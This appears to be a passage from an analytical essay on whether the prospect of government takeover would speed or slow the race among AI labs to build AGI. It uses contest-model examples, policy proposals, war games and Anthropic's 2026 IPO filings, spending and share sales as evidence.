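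The sanctioned firm could use its official status to borrow cheaply and buy its competitors. The competitors' owners would get something, but probably not much, because their companies would have no licence. They might do better to own shares in every contender from the start, as Bostrom suggests for investors who worry about one company gaining a monopoly. An investor with equal stakes in all four firms in the example would not care which one won, and would want all of them to spend less.

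However, such investors don't decide how fast the firms develop AI. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three asset managers that hold shares in almost every large company, control about a quarter of the shareholder votes at S&P 500 companies. But Bostrom notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta, and a firm's founders and executives usually have most of their wealth in it.

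### Plans that share the reward

Other proposals would bring the trailing firms into the project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs. It would begin with an agreement and a pilot project, grow as the pilot produced results, and later "fold in remaining projects". Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The effect on racing would depend on how the terms for firms in the pilot compared with those for later entrants. If the pilot terms were much better, firms would race for a place in it.

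In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. They would let investors receive the profits from any model the project could safely sell, and perhaps pay less tax. In a note, they imagine dividing the revenue among the labs according to each one's market value at the time of a merger.

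A rule like that could make firms race harder than selection would. Suppose each firm's market value depends entirely on its spending, so a firm that does 30% of the spending gets 30% of the merged company. Every extra dollar then buys a larger share of the whole 1,600, including the 800 that the four firms would otherwise have received regardless of where they finished. Each firm spends 300, twice as much as without a takeover. Firms would compete to raise their valuations before the merger, whether or not that brought AGI closer.

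In practice, the effect would probably be smaller and would vary between firms. Google and Meta owe much of their market value to advertising, so they would receive a large share even if their models were mediocre, and spending another billion dollars on AI would barely change that share. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a strong reason to spend because their valuations depend almost entirely on what investors think of their AI. The Harrises also warn that the rule could let large companies shape government policy in their own favor.

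Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves the same question open. It describes a body, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, that would have a monopoly on developing AGI and hire "a company or companies" to do the work. Hiring one company would create a contest for the contract, while hiring all the leading labs would remove much of the reason to beat the others. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists roughly 400 questions that still need research, including how a US national project would bring in other AI projects. Firms therefore have to guess the terms, and could easily race or relax depending on their guesses.

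A state could also centralise only the training of the largest models and let private firms compete to sell products built on them. Firms that were not chosen could then keep much of their business, and the gap between them and the chosen firm would stay modest.

### Racing to get into the project

Governments can get a trailing firm to join a central project by offering it a share of the income or by making it impossible to operate outside the project. Belfield relies mainly on access to chips. Advanced AI chips are scarce, and a government could stop firms that refused its conditions from getting enough of them to train the largest models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might give a president similar power.

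The government could bring a firm in by paying it or by threatening it, but the two methods have opposite effects on the race. A firm worth 200 on its own would want about 200 to join voluntarily, so the losers' reward would stay at 200. If the government first cut off its chips and left it worth 20, it would accept slightly more than 20. A firm that foresaw this would try much harder not to lose. So the effect of giving every lab an incentive to join depends on whether the government pays them or threatens them.

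Bostrom mentions that the unusual governance structures of some AI companies include commitments to step aside and support a competing AGI project under certain conditions. A lab that meant to keep such a promise would lose less by coming second, but rivals can't easily check whether it would follow through, especially if it could dispute that the conditions had been met.

The most thorough discussion of whether one project would be better than several is *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They find the overall case very unclear and tentatively guess that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. They point out that a single Western project would have no Western competitors, so at first sight it would have much less reason to hurry. The effect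 on the race with China is uncertain, because a faster American project might gain such a large lead that both sides relaxed, or it might make China speed up too.

That comparison, between a world with one project and a world with several, leaves out how firms behave while they wait for the single project to form. The selection example suggests that they might race harder then than if nobody had ever proposed a single project. The same policy could speed up the race before the government chooses a firm and slow it down afterwards. The earlier rush might do little harm if the government chose before any firm had a very dangerous model. But Aschenbrenner's forecast of a late reaction implies that the government would wait until one firm was on the verge of AGI, and the rush would then come at the worst time.

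Announcing the terms of a takeover early would reduce racing. If the government promised equal shares to all the leading labs, it would remove the reason to rush. Naming its chosen firm now would do the same, but would be very hard to defend politically. Firms will keep racing if they believe the government will back whichever of them is ahead on some unknown date.

### Leaders who want influence

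The examples so far assume that firms want money. Many people who run AI labs also want to decide how AGI is built and what it is used for, and a takeover affects that goal quite differently.

Suppose a chief executive values the money from winning at 400 and being in charge of AGI at 600. If the government takes 60% of the money but leaves the executive in charge, the executive keeps 160 + 600 = 760. If it buys the company at full price and appoints someone else, the executive keeps only 400. The takeover that leaves owners 40% of the money would therefore discourage this executive from racing much less than the one that pays them in full. Bostrom's plan for different classes of share shows how far control can be separated from income. Founders might hold shares with 1,000 votes each, while ordinary investors held shares with one vote and the same claim on profits. A founder with enough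 high-vote shares could give up most of the company's income and still run it.

Evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises he thought OpenAI's leaders tolerated poor security because better security would slow them down, and if they fell behind they would "lose all their power and chance at glory". He said he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Seeking such power would be rational if AGI were as powerful as some people expect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated sharply enough. It also says that not much might happen and that competitors might soon catch up.

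If the first possibility is right, money hardly matters, because whoever runs the project would have far more power than any billionaire. But a government that believed this would be very unlikely to leave a private citizen in charge, so private citizens would have the least chance of keeping influence over the project in the case where it matters most.

How much the prospect of a takeover slows an influence-seeking leader depends on who would be in charge afterwards. If the government would install its own people whichever firm won, winning would give executives no extra influence and so no reason to hurry on that account. But if the winner's executives would help run the project, they would still have that reason, perhaps a stronger one. Bostrom points out that a company in a competitive market has little influence over AGI's effects on the world, because if it refuses to build something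 harmful, a rival may build it. If only one company were licensed, it could refuse without a rival taking its place, provided officials let it. Some leaders might therefore prefer a supervised monopoly to an open market that they were winning.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee in October 2027 that includes several officials and the leaders of OpenBrain, the leading AI company. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, in one of the endings the superintelligence is loyal to this committee and gives its members extremely good advice on how to pursue their own goals. The heads of the trailing companies have no comparable position, so for anyone who wants influence, the gap between first and second place is much larger than ordinary competition would produce.

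In the scenario, the chief executive's position is less safe than this suggests. The White House considers a replacement it trusts more, and backs off only after intense protests by employees. Similarly, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The scenario is less convincing here, because most of OpenBrain's human employees can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and it is hard to see why their protests would still matter to the White House four months later. An executive who relies on loyal staff for protection should expect that protection to weaken as AI takes over the research.

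Executives might also care more about the results than about being in charge. An executive who believes, as Altman has suggested, that a government project might be a better way to build AGI would lose little in a takeover. One who expects the government to use AGI for mass surveillance would lose a lot, but coming second would not prevent the surveillance if the government took over whichever firm won. That executive would have more reason to campaign against the takeover than to win the race.

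### Would the government choose the leader?

Selection makes first place more valuable only if the government picks the leading firm. It might prefer a firm it trusts, or an obedient one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a warning, because OpenAI stepped in within hours of Anthropic's refusal. *A Piece on the Board* (Jordamøn, 2026) concludes that a state will treat such a company as a strategic asset and will move, compel or replace it as it sees fit.

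Suppose the chosen firm still gets 900 and the others nothing, but the government picks the leader only 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Finishing first is then worth 675 on average and finishing behind is worth 75. The gap falls to 600 and, under the contest formula, each firm spends 112.5, less than the 150 it would spend with no takeover. A takeover would speed up the race in this example only if the government chose the leader more than about 92% of the time.

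That is a demanding condition, and few firms could be so sure of a government's judgement. But it is this demanding only if the losers would get little in an open market. If each loser would have got 600, the prospect of selection speeds up the race as long as the government picks the leader more than about 58% of the time. The objection is therefore strong if AGI would be close to a winner-takes-all market, and much weaker if several labs would otherwise share it.

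Officials would probably weigh capability and trust together. They might rule out any lab that was far behind and choose the most cooperative of the rest. Labs would then have strong reason to stay within a few months of the leader, but much less reason to overtake it. This would keep the trailing labs spending while easing some of the pressure on the leader. Capability still mattered to the Pentagon, since the military reportedly kept using Claude during the dispute.

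Firms would also compete for the government's trust. They could hire former officials, tighten security, accept inspectors, or offer the government shares, as OpenAI has. The more the government's favour is worth, the more they will spend to get it. Some of that spending would make AI development safer, particularly if officials rewarded good security and careful testing.

Competing to be the state's chosen developer could also weaken the limits that labs place on their own models. After what happened to Anthropic, a rival that hopes to become the sole licensed developer of AGI has a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon wants. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's government contract requires security clearances, which leads to staff who sympathise with AI safety being sidelined or dismissed for fear that they might become whistleblowers. If a government chose the most obedient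 firm, it might slow the race for capability but still end up with a less careful developer.

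## What the spending, share sales and filings of AI firms show

Labs and their owners should behave differently long before a takeover if they expect one. If investors expect the state to reduce what a lab can earn, they should pay less for its shares. Raising money then becomes more expensive for the lab, so it should order fewer chips. Owners who fear a later seizure should release models early and sell some of their own shares while they can. A lab that hopes to become the state's chosen developer should seek close ties with the armed forces. A lab that expects a rescue should borrow heavily, especially if its lenders also expect one and charge low interest.

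Anthropic is the best place to look for these signs. It has clashed with the government more than any other frontier lab, and it had to publish detailed accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### What investors paid

Anthropic was not publicly traded when the Pentagon labelled its models a supply chain risk in March, so it had no daily share price to show how investors reacted. Funding rounds are the next best evidence. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation exceeded OpenAI's, which was $852 billion when it raised $122 billion in March.

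Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November, issuing 956 million new shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. It also arranged to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The two sales raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The public offering alone raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, which made Anthropic worth about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17.

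Revenue growth explains much of the rise in Anthropic's valuation since May. Investors then paid about 21 times annual revenue, which was running at $47 billion. In November they paid about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion ($16.8 billion for the quarter). Between those dates, the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, officials discussed taking shares in the labs, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label. None of this visibly lowered the multiple investors would pay, even though Anthropic's growth had slowed and the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October. US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

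Some people noticed the political risk. Four days after the order to suspend Fable 5, Roytburg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the problem was the government's ability to shut the company down. But when Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, explained the autumn fall in AI shares to WGCU, she cited ordinary commercial worries, namely a possible bubble and doubts about returns.

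Share prices also fluctuate too much to reveal a moderate fear of takeover. Suppose that $1 trillion of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation reflects its ordinary business and $500 billion reflects its chance of reaching AGI first. If investors came to expect that owners would keep only 70% of the AGI prize, the company's value would fall by $150 billion, or 10%. That is less than the 13% its shares fell between the opening and the close of their first day.

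The same problem makes it hard to judge how investors reacted to the reports of a state share. OpenAI was still private on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake. SpaceX was already listed, but it also builds rockets, so a 5% loss on one of its businesses would hardly affect its share price.

### Ordering computing power after the dispute began

Anthropic's spending is more informative, because its managers knew what the government could do to them when they signed many of their largest contracts. In April, about two months after the Pentagon's threats, they agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Between May and October, they signed and amended deals with SpaceXAI that commit Anthropic to spending as much as $120.5 billion by 2029. Anthropic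 expects SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, after which it will pay about $3.1 billion a month.

The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud-computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and reported that Anthropic could not cancel most of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures are far more than the $7.3 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

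Anthropic signed these deals after February, so it was not just meeting earlier commitments. A lack of money didn't force its managers to ignore the threat either. By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had about $131 billion of it, so it could have ordered less and kept more of its cash. Its managers evidently either didn't think a takeover would make the extra computing power a waste of money or thought that falling behind would be worse.

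thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus supports the second explanation. Anthropic's central plan is to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It will accept outside evaluators on its own, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. So Anthropic sees a large gap between first and second place, and the contest model implies that it would then spend heavily even if it expected the state to take some of the winnings.

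In June, Google also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, which could make Anthropic's lead fleeting, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google can fund a lot from its profits, so its decision to raise more suggests that it did not expect the government to spoil the investment.

### What Anthropic told investors about the government

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their main risks in a prospectus, known as a Form S-1. They tend to list every risk they can think of, because buyers can sue over an omission. Anthropic's filing, which became public on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

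Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the company could bear losing their business. But Anthropic warns investors that officials' opinions of it could also affect its relations with commercial customers and partners, and that the government could again restrict its models as it did in June. Reuters, in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, contrasts this with SpaceX's filing, which warned mainly about losing work from government agencies.

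Anthropic also says that its public position on AI safety could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors the Department of War suggested using the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits on military use.

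Commentators disagree about how fully Anthropic's filing covers government seizure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" with the Pentagon dispute among the political risks that stood out. Two weeks later Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, wrote that Anthropic may have left out the risk that the government would take control of it cheaply. Both could be right, since Anthropic could mention nationalization in general terms without telling investors how little the government might have to pay.

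Neither the mention nor the omission is very informative, because lawyers write these sections and describe a 1% risk in much the same language as a 40% risk. The filing's examples from Anthropic's own experience are more informative, and none of them involved government ownership.

### Two shares that control the company

Porcaro's argument depends on how Anthropic has separated control from income. People who buy its shares on the exchange get a claim on its profits but cannot outvote its founders. One special share, held by a company the founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Another lets a trust appoint a majority of the board. Neither special share carries any claim on the profits.

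A government that wanted to run Anthropic could therefore seize just those two shares. The Constitution would require payment, but two shares with no claim on income might cost far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic then hoped for. Porcaro accepts that a court would probably put some price on control. He thinks shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and judges might be sceptical of the novel approach. He doesn't expect a seizure soon.

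Ordinary shareholders might lose very little, because they would keep their claim on the profits and never had control. If officials kept running the business commercially, the compensation share c could be close to 1 for these investors even if nobody paid them. But if officials used the company's computers for military research, profits would collapse, and shareholders might struggle to win compensation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their interests. A government could argue that shareholders had bought in on those terms.

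The founders, by contrast, would keep the value of their ordinary shares as long as the business did well, but lose the power to decide what it builds. Investors and founders at the same lab could therefore expect the same takeover and draw different conclusions from it. The investors might keep funding the race, while the founders might feel they had lost the main thing they were racing for.

Other AI companies share Anthropic's weakness. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes, and the non-profit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock but appoints the whole board. Porcaro points out that concentrating control in so few hands leaves a government with less to seize.

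### Early sales, military work and borrowing

Owners who feared a later seizure would likely be taking money out now. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, or roughly $270 million each on average. But that is only about one in every 800 of the company's shares. The company itself was due to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so almost all the money went into the business.

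The founders might have wanted to sell more, but buyers dislike seeing founders leave, and insiders normally have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell freely. Sales in 2027 will be better evidence of how much the founders want to sell. The listing also makes sense as protection against a government takeover, even if Anthropic planned it only to raise money. It lets shareholders sell easily, spreads ownership among people who vote, and creates a market price that courts could use to set compensation.

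Anthropic doesn't seem to be hurrying its models out either. It kept Mythos from general release in the spring. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to "business or political pressure". His promise is weaker evidence than the restriction on Mythos, because it required no sacrifice that day and the company commits in its filing to keeping pace with its rivals.

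The record on military work is mixed. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep its limits on military use, but its founders tell investors that the company already works with the federal government on cybersecurity and intelligence collection. OpenAI took on the Pentagon's work instead, and SpaceX calls its relations with government agencies critical. Military contracts would be worth having even if the state never backed one lab, though these companies may also hope that officials will choose them if it does.

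Lenders show little sign of expecting a rescue of Anthropic. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5%, according to thezvi. Lenders who were sure of a bailout would accept a much lower yield. Anthropic has also raised much of its money through shares and notes that convert into shares, which a rescue would be least likely to protect. However, the government has spent the year fighting Anthropic, so lenders might expect it to treat other labs more favorably.

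### What happened in war games

Share prices can't show how firms would behave with AGI only months away, but war games offer a rough idea. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, as they try to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews in which an expert in drawing out people's judgements questioned the three lead facilitators about 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

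The firms generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Rivals usually cooperated only when a state made them, through nationalization or a public-private partnership. Teams found nationalization easier in China and partnerships easier in the United States, which fits forecasts of joint ventures and gradual control better than forecasts of outright seizure by the American government. Governments tended to react late. Like Anthropic and the Pentagon, the teams playing American companies and American leaders often disagreed about autonomous weapons. The teams settled by trading policy or resources, but Anthropic and the Pentagon have reached no such deal.

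In these games, the possibility that a government would step in did not stop firms from racing. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. If players had learned to expect this, they should have seen only a small gap between first and second, yet they still raced.

The evidence has serious limits. It consists of what three facilitators remembered and thought important. The players had no shares to lose, so a takeover could not hurt them as it would hurt a real founder, and people who choose to play a game about a race probably want to race. Most importantly, governments could intervene in every game, so we can't compare these firms with firms that knew they would be left alone, which might have raced even harder. A better experiment would run the same game many times, tell half the groups in advance that the state would merge the leading labs on equal terms, and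 compare how much the two halves spent on speed.

### Why rising investment does not settle the matter

Investment can rise even while fear of a takeover holds it back. In the contest formula, if the prize tripled but owners came to expect to keep only 70% of it, spending would rise to 2.1 times its old level. An observer would see a boom, although spending would have tripled without the fear.

Owners might also be counting on money they can earn before anyone reaches AGI. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72 billion of that came from accounting charges on notes and similar instruments whose value rose with the company's. Its adjusted operating income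 was $1.6 billion. Managers who expect a government takeover in 2029 can still sensibly order computing power if it earns its cost back within a few years.

That explains the orders better than it explains the share price. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that the valuation rests on projected revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. Even if a third of $200 billion were profit, shareholders would need more than 20 years to earn back $1.5 trillion. So people who paid $83 a share cannot expect a seizure in 2029 that leaves them with nothing. They must think that a takeover is unlikely, that it would leave most of their income alone, or that the government would compensate them properly.

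Disbelief is the simplest of these, and the administration's conduct this autumn makes it reasonable. But it may come more from inattention than from considered judgement, since Weiss Ratings, which sells investment advice, also says that few analysts ask whether the state will let Anthropic keep its profits. If so, prices could fall suddenly when a crisis makes investors consider the question.

Investors who expect a takeover may also expect to be paid in full for their shares. Someone who bought at $83 and received the market price on the day of a seizure would probably lose only future gains. Porcaro's two-share scenario shows how that expectation could be wrong, but the idea is new and no court has ruled on it.

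People who care little about money would also keep spending, whatever they expected to be paid. The share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority of votes has no financial value, which suggests that they care about control at least partly for its own sake. Such motives could explain why managers order so much computing power, but are less likely to explain why pension funds and other outside investors pay for it.

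Researchers will soon be able to separate some of these explanations. Anthropic's shares now have a daily price, so researchers can measure how that price reacts to political news, as the study of the Clinton health plan did for drug companies. They can compare it with other technology shares when a court rules on the Pentagon's label, or when the Super Intelligence Force finishes its work in February. One company is not enough to repeat the whole study. But a sharp fall in the share price on news of state control, with no matching fall in Anthropic's orders for computing power, would suggest that investors fear a takeover more than the lab's leaders do.
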